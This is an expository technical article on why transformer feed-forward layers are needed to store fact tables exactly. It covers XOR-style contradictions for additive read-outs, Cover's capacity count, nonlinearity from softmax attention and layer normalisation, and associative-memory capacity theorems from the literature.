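# How feed-forward layers turn what attention retrieves into exact next-token predictions

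## How a transformer gets from context to next token

A transformer is a type of neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text from the tokens before it. Most current language models are transformers, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a feed-forward layer, usually abbreviated MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. After the final layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

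To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", a model needs both names, because other Michaels and other Jordans play other sports or none. Attention can bring the two names together in one vector. In many cases, algebraic or counting limits prevent the final matrix from mapping that vector to the right sport for this athlete and thousands of others at once, so the model also needs the nonlinear step inside the MLP.

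### From the prompt to a prediction without an MLP

This example uses a one-layer transformer and assumes that each of the six words in the prompt is one token. The embedding matrix is a table of learned vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The model predicts the next token from the last position, which holds the word "of". We call the embedding of this word x.

On its own, x is nearly useless here. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that a transformer with no layers can at best approximate how often each token follows the current one. That is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack", but it gives no hint that "basketball" should follow "of".

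Attention fetches the rest of the context. An attention head computes a score for every position up to the current one:

sⱼ = (Qx)·(Kxⱼ) / √d

Here xⱼ is the embedding at position j, Q and K are learned matrices, and d is the length of the two vectors in the dot product. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The head's output is then a weighted sum of transformed embeddings, with O as another learned matrix:

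A = Σⱼ aⱼ O xⱼ

If the weights are 0.4 on "Michael", 0.4 on "Jordan" and 0.2 on "sport" (invented numbers), then A is the sum of the three tokens' transformed vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Real layers run many heads in parallel and add up their outputs, and A can stand for that total.

The model adds A to x. The running sum at each position is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard account of it: at any layer it equals the original embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP layers have added so far. In a model without an MLP, the last step follows at once:

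logits = U(x + A)

The matrix U has one row per vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with x + A, so the read-out is linear. A second softmax turns the logits z into probabilities, pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ), without changing their order.

### What the feed-forward layer adds

With an MLP between attention and the read-out, the equation becomes:

logits = U(x + A + V·σ(W(x + A)))

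The matrix W maps x + A to a longer list of numbers. The activation function σ acts on each number separately, then V maps the result back to the size of the residual stream, and the model adds it to the stream. Textbooks often use ReLU for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many models use GELU, a smoother curve with a similar shape. The equation omits constant offsets (biases) because an input dimension that always equals one can replace them.

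Sanderson and Sun (2024) give the sizes of these matrices for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in *How might LLMs store facts*, a lesson from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, and each MLP has four times as many neurons, just under 50,000. W and V each hold about 604 million numbers. Across all 96 layers, the MLPs contain about 116 billion of the model's 175 billion parameters, around two thirds.

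The layer is easier to think about one neuron at a time. Put h for x + A. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it (with the bias put back here), the MLP is a sum over neurons:

MLP(h) = Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·h + bᵢ) vᵢ

Each neuron i has an input direction wᵢ, which is a row of W, and an output direction vᵢ, which is a column of V. The dot product wᵢ·h measures how far h points along the input direction. If wᵢ·h + bᵢ is positive, where bᵢ is the neuron's bias, the neuron fires, and the layer adds vᵢ, multiplied by that sum, to the residual stream. This structure is why some researchers describe the MLP as a key-value memory.

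Sanderson and Sun build a neuron of this kind for Michael Jordan. They suppose that one direction in the vector space stands for the first name Michael, another for the last name Jordan and a third for basketball, and that all three are nearly perpendicular. The neuron's input direction is the sum of the Michael and Jordan directions, its bias is −1, and its output direction is basketball. In the idealised case where each dot product is 1 or 0, the arithmetic is as follows.

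| Name in the context | Michael part | Jordan part | Sum with bias −1 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Serena Williams | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron is an AND gate that adds the basketball direction for the full name but nothing for the first or last name alone. Its output direction could also include the Chicago Bulls and the number 23, since one vector can carry several associations.

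The example is too neat in two ways. First, a one-layer model has to do all the work at "of", whereas a deeper model can look up the sport at the name and move the answer to "of" later. In Sanderson and Sun's version, an earlier attention layer has already carried "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the MLP acts. Second, as Sanderson and Sun point out, individual neurons in real models very rarely represent a single clean feature such as one athlete's name. The AND gate therefore shows what a neuron can do but is poor evidence of how trained networks divide up the work.

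Newer designs alter the layer somewhat. Barez and colleagues list SwiGLU, used in Llama 3, and mixture-of-experts, used in DeepSeek-V3. SwiGLU is a gated variant that multiplies each neuron's activation by a second linear function of the input. Mixture-of-experts sends each position through only a few of many separate MLPs. Both designs still add up output directions in amounts that depend nonlinearly on the input.

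### Where the computation stops being linear

Without σ, the MLP would add nothing to what the model can express. The equation would reduce to logits = U(I + VW)(x + A), where I is the identity matrix. U(I + VW) is a single matrix, so a different linear read-out could do the same job without the MLP.

With σ in place, only a neuron's activation responds to a combination of tokens in a way that no sum of separate contributions reproduces. The neuron's input is still a sum, to which "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport" each add or subtract their own amount, scaled by the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues note that a neuron in the last MLP also affects the logits linearly. Neuron i adds a fixed list of scores, U·vᵢ, multiplied by its activation.

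Two other operations in a transformer are nonlinear, which complicates the comparison. One is the softmax that sets the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record these weights, then running it again with the weights frozen. In a model that has only attention layers, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens. (They trace certain errors of such models to the way attention splits up three-token patterns.) Computing the weights in the first place is still nonlinear. In the first layer, the score for "Jordan" depends only on "Jordan", "of" and their positions, but its weight also depends on every other token in the context, because the softmax normalizes over all the scores.

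Modern models apply layer normalisation before each attention and MLP layer, and usually once more before the read-out. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The division scales the whole vector by one positive number. Just before the read-out, this scales the contributions of all components equally, so, leaving aside the learned constant, it does not change the order of the logits. Before an MLP, the scaling has more effect because it changes how far each neuron's input is from the threshold set by the bias.

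Elhage et al. and Barez et al. both leave normalisation out of their main equations, which is reasonable for tracing contributions. But normalisation's scaling factor depends on the whole vector, and therefore on which tokens occur together, so a theorem about strictly linear read-outs doesn't carry over exactly to a trained model that normalises.

### Three meanings of "exact"

*Exact prediction*, without further qualification, means that the right token gets the highest logit, by any margin, for every stored item. This is the weakest meaning of the term.

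A stricter requirement is that the right token's probability be close to 1, which depends on how far its logit leads the others. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and all the wrong ones have the same logit. If the right token leads by 1, it ranks first, but softmax gives it a probability of only about 0.005%. It needs a lead of about 15.4 to reach 99%. Multiplying U by a constant multiplies every lead by that constant, so a network that ranks the right token first for every fact on a finite list can reach any probability short of 1 with larger weights. Whether a network can store a table at all therefore depends on whether it can rank the right tokens first.

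Reproducing a long passage verbatim is much harder, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Ferrando and colleagues start their primer from this identity. The table shows the chance of reproducing a whole passage at different per-token success rates.

| Success per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
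| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

With an error rate of 1% per token, nearly two thirds of 100-token passages contain at least one error. Cutting the rate to 0.1% eliminates the errors in most of those passages. A part of the network that improves per-token accuracy by less than one percentage point can therefore turn a model that usually fails to recite a passage into one that usually succeeds.

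If the rates are probabilities and the model samples its output from them, the product is exact. If they are accuracies (the share of tokens for which the right one ranks first), the table also assumes that errors are independent, which may not hold. Suppose 100-token passages contain one error each on average. If every passage has exactly one error, none is error-free, but if all the errors fall in 1% of the passages, 99% are. The 37% figure applies to the case in between, where errors occur at random.

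### Facts and rules

The predictions a model must get exactly right also differ in kind. In a series of posts on how language models recall facts, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to explain networks from their weights and internal activations, distinguished memorisation from generalisation. In a pure memorisation task, the examples a learner has seen don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. For instance, knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help predict Donovan Mitchell's. In a generalisation task, the examples reveal a rule that covers new cases, as when someone who has learned to add can answer sums they have never seen.

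To isolate pure memorisation, the DeepMind team scattered points on a plane and gave each one a random colour. The colours follow no pattern, so the only way to get them all right is to store each one.

Much real knowledge falls somewhere in between, in what the team describes as memorisation with rules of thumb. For example, adding "s" gives the right plural for most English nouns but the wrong one for "child". If 90% accuracy is enough, a model may need only this rule, but to predict every plural exactly it must also memorise the exceptions.

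There is some evidence that memorisation and general computation can be distinguished in a network's weights. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* examines how much the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) changes when the weights shift slightly in different directions. The loss changes more along directions used for general computation, where a shift affects many examples, than along directions tied to memorised data, where it affects very few. The separation isn't clean, because the loss also changes little along directions tied to other patterns that the network rarely uses.

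Recalling an athlete's sport is almost pure memorisation, which is why the DeepMind team chose the task for its study. However, a simple classifier given only the embedding of a name's last token beats an uninformed guess at the sport, and the name's cultural origin may also help. A model can therefore do better than chance without having stored a single full name. The team still treated the task as memorisation because the model's accuracy was well above what the team expected from such hints.

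## Why adding up retrieved features cannot store every table of facts

If a one-layer transformer without an MLP must predict the next token from two earlier ones, and its attention weights are the same whichever two tokens appear, then its logits are additive, meaning that each logit is a sum of one contribution per input token, with no term for the pair. Such a model can store some tables of facts, but there are tables of only four facts that it cannot store.

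### Four facts that contradict each other

The first token is a₁ or a₂, the second is b₁ or b₂, and the next token is X or Y:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | X | Y |
| a₂ | Y | X |

Let D(a, b) be the logit of X minus the logit of Y. Both logits are sums over tokens, so their difference is too:

D(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c

Here p(a) is the first token's contribution, q(b) is the second token's, and c collects everything that stays the same across the four prompts, including the direct contribution of the current token. D must be positive where X is right and negative where Y is right:

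p(a₁) + q(b₁) + c > 0

p(a₂) + q(b₂) + c > 0

p(a₁) + q(b₂) + c < 0

p(a₂) + q(b₁) + c < 0

Adding the top two lines gives p(a₁) + p(a₂) + q(b₁) + q(b₂) + 2c > 0. Adding the bottom two gives the same total but requires it to be negative, so no numbers can satisfy all four lines. Longer vectors, more heads or more training make no difference, because the argument doesn't depend on any of them.

Programmers know this table as exclusive or (XOR). Of the 16 ways to fill a two-by-two table with X and Y, only this one and its mirror image fail. Larger tables fail far more often. A full table with two possible answers has an additive solution exactly when no two rows and two columns form the crossed pattern above. (Without that pattern, the rows form a ranking in which each row's X entries include all those of the next, and suitable values of p and q follow from the ranking.) Counting the tables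 that pass this test gives:

| Size of table | Possible tables | Tables with an additive solution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 230 | 45% |
| 4 × 4 | 65,536 | 6,902 | 11% |
| 5 × 5 | 33,554,432 | 329,462 | 1% |

Real tables are easier to store because they don't pair every first name with every last name. If a table includes Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps but no other Jordan or Phelps, the last name can supply the sport and the first name can contribute nothing. A contradiction requires a closed loop of facts in which each fact shares a token with the next and the answers alternate between X and Y. Without any loop, the model can store every choice of answers, because the tokens' contributions can be set one fact at a time, in an order where each new fact includes a token whose contribution is still free. With n first names and n last names, though,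 any table of 2n or more facts contains at least one loop, and whether the answers around it alternate is a matter of chance.

### The repair with two neurons

If we code a₁ and b₁ as 0, and a₂ and b₂ as 1, attention can deliver the sum a + b. The sum is 0 or 2 when the answer is X and 1 when it is Y. As the sum increases, a linear read-out can only rise steadily or fall steadily, but the logit of Y has to rise and then fall.

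Two ReLU neurons, n₁ = ReLU(a + b) and n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), provide the nonlinearity. The logit of Y is n₁ − 2n₂, and the logit of X is fixed at 0.5.

| Prompt | a + b | n₁ | n₂ | Logit of Y | Logit of X | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, b₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | X |
| a₁, b₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Y |
| a₂, b₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Y |
| a₂, b₂ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | X |

Only n₂ acts nonlinearly here. The sum a + b is never negative, so n₁ equals it, and in a transformer the residual stream already carries that sum past the MLP. The neuron n₂ is the same AND gate as in the Michael Jordan example and fires only when a₂ and b₂ occur together. In that case the sum alone would give Y a high logit, and the read-out uses n₂ to cancel it.

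### "Keep in mind" and "keep at bay"

Elhage and colleagues found a similar but milder problem in trained one-layer models that have attention but no MLP. They describe each head's behavior using triples of tokens called skip-trigrams, such as "keep … in mind". Here "keep" is the source token, which appears earlier in the text, "in" is the current token, and "mind" is the output. The head's effect is the product of two factors. The first is how strongly the head attends from "in" to "keep", which depends on the source and current tokens. The second is how much attending to "keep" raises the logit of "mind", which depends on the source and output tokens.

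No factor depends on all three tokens. If one head raises the logit of the last token in "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also do so in "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues call this a bug "in some sense", though probably a worthwhile tradeoff for the model. They report seeing such errors often but say their published examples are slightly cherry-picked, and they did not measure how much the errors reduce prediction accuracy. Copying, which means raising the logit of whatever token a head attends to, avoids the problem because it needs no term for a combination of tokens. In one model they examined, 10 of 12 heads appeared to be largely copying.

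The "keep" error is a limitation of one head with one output map. The whole model can still predict the right word, because the current token also contributes directly to the logits. Suppose that "keep" adds 5 to both "mind" and "bay", "in" adds 1 to "mind", "at" adds 1 to "bay", and every other word has a logit of 3. After "keep … in", "mind" has a logit of 6 and "bay" has 5. After "keep … at", these values are swapped. Without "keep", neither word's logit exceeds 1, so the model predicts another word. The model therefore predicts the right word after both phrases, although the wrong one still has a sizeable probability until the weights grow. A second head could also separate the two phrases.

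A contradiction would require another verb with the opposite pattern, such as "hold … in bay" and "hold … at mind" (both invented). The resulting crossed table has no solution if the attention weights are fixed, but a real head can vary its weights with the current token. It could give the earlier verb a weight of 0.9 in "keep … in" and "hold … at" and 0.1 in the other two phrases, with the remaining attention on a token that contributes nothing. If each verb at full weight adds 1 to the lead of "mind" over "bay", and each preposition directly subtracts 0.5, then "mind" leads by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 where it should win and trails by 0.4 where "bay" should win. One head therefore gets all four phrases right without an MLP. The strict impossibility applies only to crossed tables where the attention weights do not depend on the combination of tokens.

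### Recognising a context is easier than reading its next token

The four pairs in the crossed table are the corners of a square. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, so a linear classifier can recognise any single pair. For example, a + b > 1.5 holds only for the pair a₂, b₂, and a − b > 0.5 only for a₂, b₁. But no straight line puts the two X corners on one side and the two Y corners on the other.

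The gap between these two abilities becomes very large in high dimensions. In *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban and Tyukin (2017) proved that, with probability above 99%, every one of 2.7 million points drawn at random from a 100-dimensional ball is linearly separable from all the others. The separating plane is easy to find because it is perpendicular to the point's own vector and crosses it just short of the point. This works because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so no other point reaches far along that direction. Gorban and Tyukin wanted to use this result to correct single errors of an AI system without disturbing the rest of its behaviour.

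Suppose instead that someone labels the points X or Y by coin flips and asks for one plane that divides the two groups. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many labellings of N points in d dimensions a plane through the origin can separate:

C(N, d) = 2 · Σₖ (N − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d − 1

The formula, usually cited from Cover's 1965 journal article, assumes that every set of d points is linearly independent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. A labelling of the first N points that a plane can separate yields two new labellings if some separating plane passes through the new point, because a slight tilt puts the point on either side. Otherwise it yields only one. Requiring the plane to pass through a given point removes one dimension,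 so C(N, d − 1) labellings yield two, and hence C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1). Repeating this step gives the sum.

For 100 dimensions, dividing the count by all 2ᴺ labellings gives these shares:

| Points | Labellings that a plane can separate |
|---|---|
| 100 | all |
| 150 | 99.998% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 250 | 0.07% |
| 300 | about 3 in a billion |

The share of two-way labellings that a linear classifier can fit is exactly one half when the number of points, N, is twice the dimension, d. As d grows, the share drops more steeply around that value, relative to d. Cover therefore proposed 2d as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. In 100 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate any one of 2.7 million random points from the rest, but it can fit an arbitrary two-way labelling of only about 200 points.

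The difference matters for a language model because millions of contexts share a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens, so a token's row in the read-out matrix must give a high score to many contexts that have nothing else in common. If every context had its own next token, recognising the context would be enough. Each context's vector could serve as the row for its token, and Gorban and Tyukin's inequalities guarantee that the right token would then get the highest logit. Cover's figure applies to any set of contexts in which only two answers compete, but it doesn't carry over directly to a full vocabulary, because each possible answer has its own row of weights.

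Sums of token vectors also allow fewer labellings than random points. In the four-fact table, the vectors for the two X pairs add up to the same total as the vectors for the two Y pairs, so the four are linearly dependent in any number of dimensions. More generally, if a model forms a sum for every pairing of n first tokens with n second tokens, the n² sums span at most 2n − 1 dimensions. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 tokens gives a million vectors in at most 1,999 dimensions, so most of GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions would go unused. Cover's count is only an upper limit for points with such dependencies. For a three-by-three grid, the formula allows 326 labellings, but only the 230 in the earlier table have an additive solution.

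A ReLU neuron removes this limitation by adding a feature that is active on only one side of a line. The neuron n₂ is positive only beyond the line a + b = 1, which separates the corner a₂, b₂ from the others, so the read-out can assign any answer to that corner without changing the rest. A model with one such neuron per context could store any table whose contexts can be recognised separately, but this is inefficient. Capacity theorems concern how many facts can share the same neurons.

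### Attention can supply the nonlinearity itself

The four-fact contradiction assumed fixed attention weights, but trained models compute theirs with a softmax, so the weights can vary with the tokens. The "hold" and "keep" example already relied on this for a combination that included the current token. The remaining case is a fact whose two tokens both come earlier, while the current token is always the same.

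Suppose a model is given the first three letters of ACQT, ADQF, BCQF or BDQT and has to predict the fourth. Each earlier letter on its own leaves T and F equally likely. Changing A to B switches the answer from T to F when the second letter is C, but from F to T when it is D. No sum of separate contributions can produce this pattern, because changing A to B would shift the sum by the same amount in both cases.

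A single first-layer head can't solve it either. The head's contribution to the difference between the logits of T and F is a weighted average over the three letters, and every weight has the same denominator, Σₖ exp(sₖ). Multiplying the whole difference, including the direct contribution of Q, by this positive number doesn't change its sign and turns it into a sum with one term per letter. The four inequalities then contradict each other as before.

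Two heads are enough to get all four strings right. From Q, the first head gives B a score of 10, C and D a score of 5, and A and Q a score of 0. Attending to C favours T by 1, attending to D favours F by 1, and attending to any other letter writes nothing. If the string begins with A, about 99% of this head's attention falls on the second letter, and it gives the right answer. If the string begins with B, nearly all its attention falls on B, and it writes almost nothing. The second head swaps the roles of A and B and the answers attached to C and D. Adding the two heads' outputs puts the correct letter ahead by about 0.98 in every string.

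Elhage and colleagues present a one-layer model as an ensemble of a bigram model, which predicts from the current token alone, and several skip-trigram models. This example shows that the description is not exact, because attention to B takes attention away from C, so the effect of C depends on B. Elhage and colleagues mention in a side note that the softmax involves every earlier token but don't pursue the point. Their method of freezing the attention weights makes the logits linear for one string at a time, but the frozen weights differ across the four strings, and no single linear map covers them all. Skip-trigrams remain a useful description if the reader treats them as competing for attention, so that the effect of each depends on what else is in the context as well as on its own weights.

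### Normalisation is nonlinear too

Layer normalisation can also avoid the contradiction. In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) solved XOR using only linear maps and normalisation. Their construction starts from the corners of the square, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) in one class and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the other, and has four steps.

1. Rotate the square by 45 degrees. The corners of the first class now have a horizontal coordinate of 0, and those of the second have −0.71 and 0.71.
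2. Keep the horizontal coordinate and set the vertical one to 0.5 for every point.
3. Divide each point by its distance from the origin. The first class lands on (0, 1), and the second on (−0.82, 0.58) and (0.82, 0.58).
4. Keep only the vertical coordinate. It is 1 for the first class and 0.58 for the second, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them.

Only the third step is nonlinear. Points further to the side have longer vectors, so dividing by length pulls them down more. The version here divides by length in two dimensions. Ni and colleagues prove that layer normalisation in three dimensions can do the same, with suitable linear maps around it.

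The position of the normalisation affects whether it can help. Dividing just before the read-out leaves the order of the logits unchanged, as *Understanding the Role of Layer Normalization in Label-Skewed Federated Learning* (2023) also points out. The XOR construction avoids this limit only because it applies a constant threshold of 0.8 after the division. A final layer normalisation could therefore avoid the four-fact contradiction if it includes a learned constant, but not if it only rescales.

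Ni and colleagues also show that a network with three neurons per layer, built only from linear maps and layer normalisation, can fit any two-way labelling of m points. The number of normalisation layers in their construction grows in proportion to m. The construction works in principle but is poorly suited to a language model with 96 layers and millions of facts, and we can't tell from the theorem how much extra width would help.

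### A neuron as an attention head

The line between attention and MLP becomes thinner still in the work of Huben and Morris (2023), *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, who showed how to replace each neuron of an MLP with an attention head. Their proof covers the activation function SiLU and rescaled versions of it. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU:

SiLU(z) = z · exp(z) / (exp(z) + 1)

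The replacement head has an internal dimension of 1. A mask lets each position attend only to itself and to a bias token, which is an extra token with fixed content. Let z be the neuron's input. The current position has a score and a value of z, and the bias token has a score and a value of 0. The softmax therefore puts a weight of exp(z) / (exp(z) + 1) on the current position, and the weighted sum is z · exp(z) / (exp(z) + 1), which is SiLU(z). The head's output vector serves as the neuron's output direction.

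Rescaling can bring SiLU arbitrarily close to ReLU. For example, SiLU(10z)/10 is 0.99995 at z = 1 and −0.00005 at z = −1, where ReLU gives 1 and 0. Heads of this kind can therefore implement the two-neuron repair almost exactly.

The conversion would add 49,152 heads to every layer of GPT-3, one per neuron, on top of the 96 it has. The number of parameters grows much less, because all the new heads can share one key matrix and each uses the same vector for its query and its value. That leaves two vectors per head, as in an ordinary neuron. The conversion also needs an attention mask that language models don't normally use. It has little to recommend it as a practical design, but it shows that an MLP is only one of several ways to provide the nonlinear response to token combinations that storing a crossed table requires.

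### Does a linear Jacobian make the MLP necessary?

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, reaches a stronger conclusion, that the MLP is necessary for generating nonlinear features. The argument uses the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives that describes how a function responds to very small changes in its input. Cirrincione shows that the Jacobian of attention with residual connections is a linear map around any fixed input, and infers that the MLP's GELU function adds curvature that no composition of attention and residual connections can produce.

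The inference fails because the Jacobian of every smooth function is a linear map at each point, even when the function is curved. For example, z² has a slope of 6 at z = 3, so near that point it is close to the straight line 9 + 6(z − 3). GELU's Jacobian is also linear at every point, so the same inference would imply that the MLP lacks nonlinearity. The claim about curvature is also false, since Huben and Morris's attention heads reproduce the curve of SiLU exactly.

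Two related statements in Cirrincione's paper are also wrong. The abstract says that the MLP creates directions outside the span of the original token embeddings, "which no stack of attention layers can produce", but one of the paper's proofs starts from an input whose vectors all lie along a single direction and shows that attention adds a second. Attention can do this because a head multiplies each vector by learned matrices, which can move it out of the original span. The paper also lists layer normalisation among the components that introduce no nonlinearity, but the XOR construction of Ni and colleagues shows that it does introduce one. Cirrincione does prove that normalisation preserves the rank of the token vectors (the number of independent directions among them) under mild conditions, but a nonlinear operation can also preserve rank.

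The paper's experiment on rank is sounder, though it concerns a different problem. Attention tends to average token vectors, and earlier theory had shown that many layers of attention alone make them all point the same way. In BERT-Base, a 12-layer language model from Google, Cirrincione found that the rank stayed near 64 through the last layer but fell to 1 by layer 6 when the residual connections were switched off. This supports the paper's view that residual connections prevent the collapse, but a model can keep its token vectors distinct and still be unable to predict the right next token from them.

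In a remark on the Jacobian result, Cirrincione concedes that attention is not linear overall and makes only the weaker claim that it cannot generate new features as efficiently as an MLP. That may well be true, given the 49,152 heads that GPT-3 would need in every layer, but the paper contains no bound on the resources needed to do the work with attention. Such a bound would have to compare how many facts each kind of network can store with the same number of parameters.

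## Theorems on how many facts fit with and without a feed-forward layer

How many facts a network can store without an MLP depends heavily on how many of those facts share an answer. A single matrix stores about as many facts per parameter as an MLP when every fact has its own answer, but its capacity, unlike the MLP's, falls sharply when many facts share a few answers. Attention layers can also store facts on their own, but the theorems that prove this make very different assumptions about embeddings, numerical precision and training.

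### A matrix as a memory

Suppose each input x has a key vector eₓ of length 1 in d dimensions, and each possible answer y has an output vector u(y), also of length 1. If f(x) is the right answer for x, a linear associative memory stores all N facts in one d × d matrix by adding up an outer product for each:

W = Σₓ u(f(x)) eₓᵀ

Multiplying this matrix by one of the keys gives:

W eₓ = u(f(x)) + Σ (e_z · eₓ) u(f(z)), with z running over all the other inputs

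The first term is the right answer, and the rest is noise from the other facts. Perpendicular keys would remove the noise, but d dimensions allow only d of them. Random keys overlap by only about 1/√d, so the memory can hold many more than d facts if some noise is acceptable.

With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, the noise vector is about three times as long as the right answer's vector. But the noise points in no particular direction, and each answer's score measures only the part of W eₓ that lies along that answer's output vector. The right answer scores about 1, and the noise typically changes any one score by about 0.1. So although the memory is far too noisy to reproduce u(f(x)), it almost certainly ranks the right answer first for all 10,000 facts. With 100,000 facts, about 1,300 wrong answers would beat the right one for a typical key.

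Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that this matrix gets every fact right, with high probability, if d² exceeds N multiplied by a power of log N. The theorem assumes random key and output vectors and a different answer for each fact. A rough calculation shows where a logarithm comes from. The noise in the right answer's lead over a rival is typically about √(2N)/d. N facts with N possible answers give about N² such leads, and the largest noise among them is about √(4 ln N) times the typical size. Keeping this below 1 requires d² > 8N ln N, which allows about 13,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions.

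Nichani and colleagues show that this memory still gives every answer correctly when each weight is rounded to a number of bits proportional to log d, and that a single step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces the matrix. They also trained matrices of many sizes and recorded the largest N at which accuracy reached 99%. In these experiments, d² grew in proportion to N log N.

### Many facts, few answers

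The same rough calculation gives about 1.3 million facts for GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, whereas Cover's count gives only about 25,000 arbitrary two-way labels for a linear classifier of that size. Both figures are correct; they differ because they assume different numbers of possible answers.

If X and Y are the only answers, the prediction depends only on which of them has the higher score:

u(X)·We − u(Y)·We = v·e, where v = Wᵀ(u(X) − u(Y))

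The d² entries of W affect the prediction only through v, which has d entries. This vector defines a plane through the origin, which is the case Cover counted. With M answers, where M is less than d, the scores depend on M·d numbers, so capacity grows roughly in proportion to M until M reaches d. The theorem therefore requires a different answer for each fact. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity may otherwise be as low as d.

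Nichani and colleagues proved that an MLP doesn't have this weakness. With m neurons, it can store N facts if md exceeds N times a power of log N, whether or not the facts share answers. When they trained MLPs on a version of the task where every input had its own answer, the md needed grew in proportion to N log N, as d² did for the matrix. When all inputs shared 32 answers, it grew in proportion to N. An MLP can also gain capacity by adding neurons, whereas a matrix can grow only if the residual stream does.

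### How the MLP suppresses the noise

The proof reduces the noise by raising the overlaps between keys to a power. If the memory could weight each stored answer by (e_z · eₓ)³ instead of e_z · eₓ, the right answer would keep its weight of 1, and an overlap of 0.03 would shrink to 0.00003. For a million facts in 1,000 dimensions, the typical noise in a lead of 1 would fall from 1.4 to about 0.005.

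Random neurons can compute such powers. Each neuron i gets a random input direction wᵢ and this output direction:

vᵢ = (1/m) Σₓ hₖ(wᵢ · eₓ) u(f(x))

Here hₖ is the Hermite polynomial of degree k. Hermite polynomials have a convenient property. For unit vectors a and b, the average of hₖ(w·a) σ(w·b) over random Gaussian directions w is a constant times (a·b)ᵏ. With enough neurons, the sum over neurons comes close to this average, so the layer's output is approximately proportional to:

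Σ_z (e_z · eₓ)ᵏ u(f(z))

A finite number of neurons leaves some sampling error, and keeping this error small requires md to exceed N. The full proof uses a variant in which the neurons start from random weights and only the input weights change, by small amounts. Nichani and colleagues argue that gradient descent can learn this variant because the loss becomes convex.

The theorem assumes an activation function that is a polynomial of high enough degree, although the trained networks used ReLU. It also requires d to be at least some fixed power of N, such as N^0.5 or N^0.1, and a smaller exponent here means a larger exponent on log N. The constants are unspecified, so the theorem describes how capacity grows with size but doesn't give an estimate for a network of any particular size.

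### A subject and a relation hidden in noise

A transformer must find the right tokens before it can look up a fact about them. Nichani and colleagues built a task that requires both steps. Each prompt contains one subject and one relation at random positions among noise tokens, followed by an end marker. The model has to predict the answer for that subject and relation, for example "Paris" for "France" and "capital". With S subjects and R relations, there are SR facts. Different relations never share an answer, so no answer for "capital" is also an answer for "language".

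A one-layer transformer with random embeddings can answer every prompt correctly using attention followed by an MLP. Each attention head has its own list of subjects or relations. It puts nearly all its attention on a listed token if the prompt contains one, and on the end marker otherwise. Together the heads write the sum of the subject's and the relation's vectors into the residual stream, and the MLP maps this sum to the answer. In the proof, each stored fact contributes in proportion to a power of the subject overlap times a power of the relation overlap, so it contributes strongly only if both match, like a soft version of the AND gate in the Michael Jordan example.

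Ignoring logarithmic factors, the MLP needs md to be at least SR, and m to be at least the number of facts that share the most common answer. The attention layer needs a total head dimension (the number of heads times the dimension of each) of at least S + R. With 100,000 subjects and heads of dimension 128, that is about 780 heads, compared with 96 per layer in GPT-3.

Attention can also solve the task without the MLP. The heads select tokens as before, but each subject now writes the sum of all answers about it, and each relation writes the sum of all its possible answers. For "France" and "capital", the scores are:

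| Candidate | From "France" | From "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Italian | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the right answer gets a point from both. Random embeddings add noise, but the proof shows that the right answer still scores at least 1.6 and every other answer at most 1.4.

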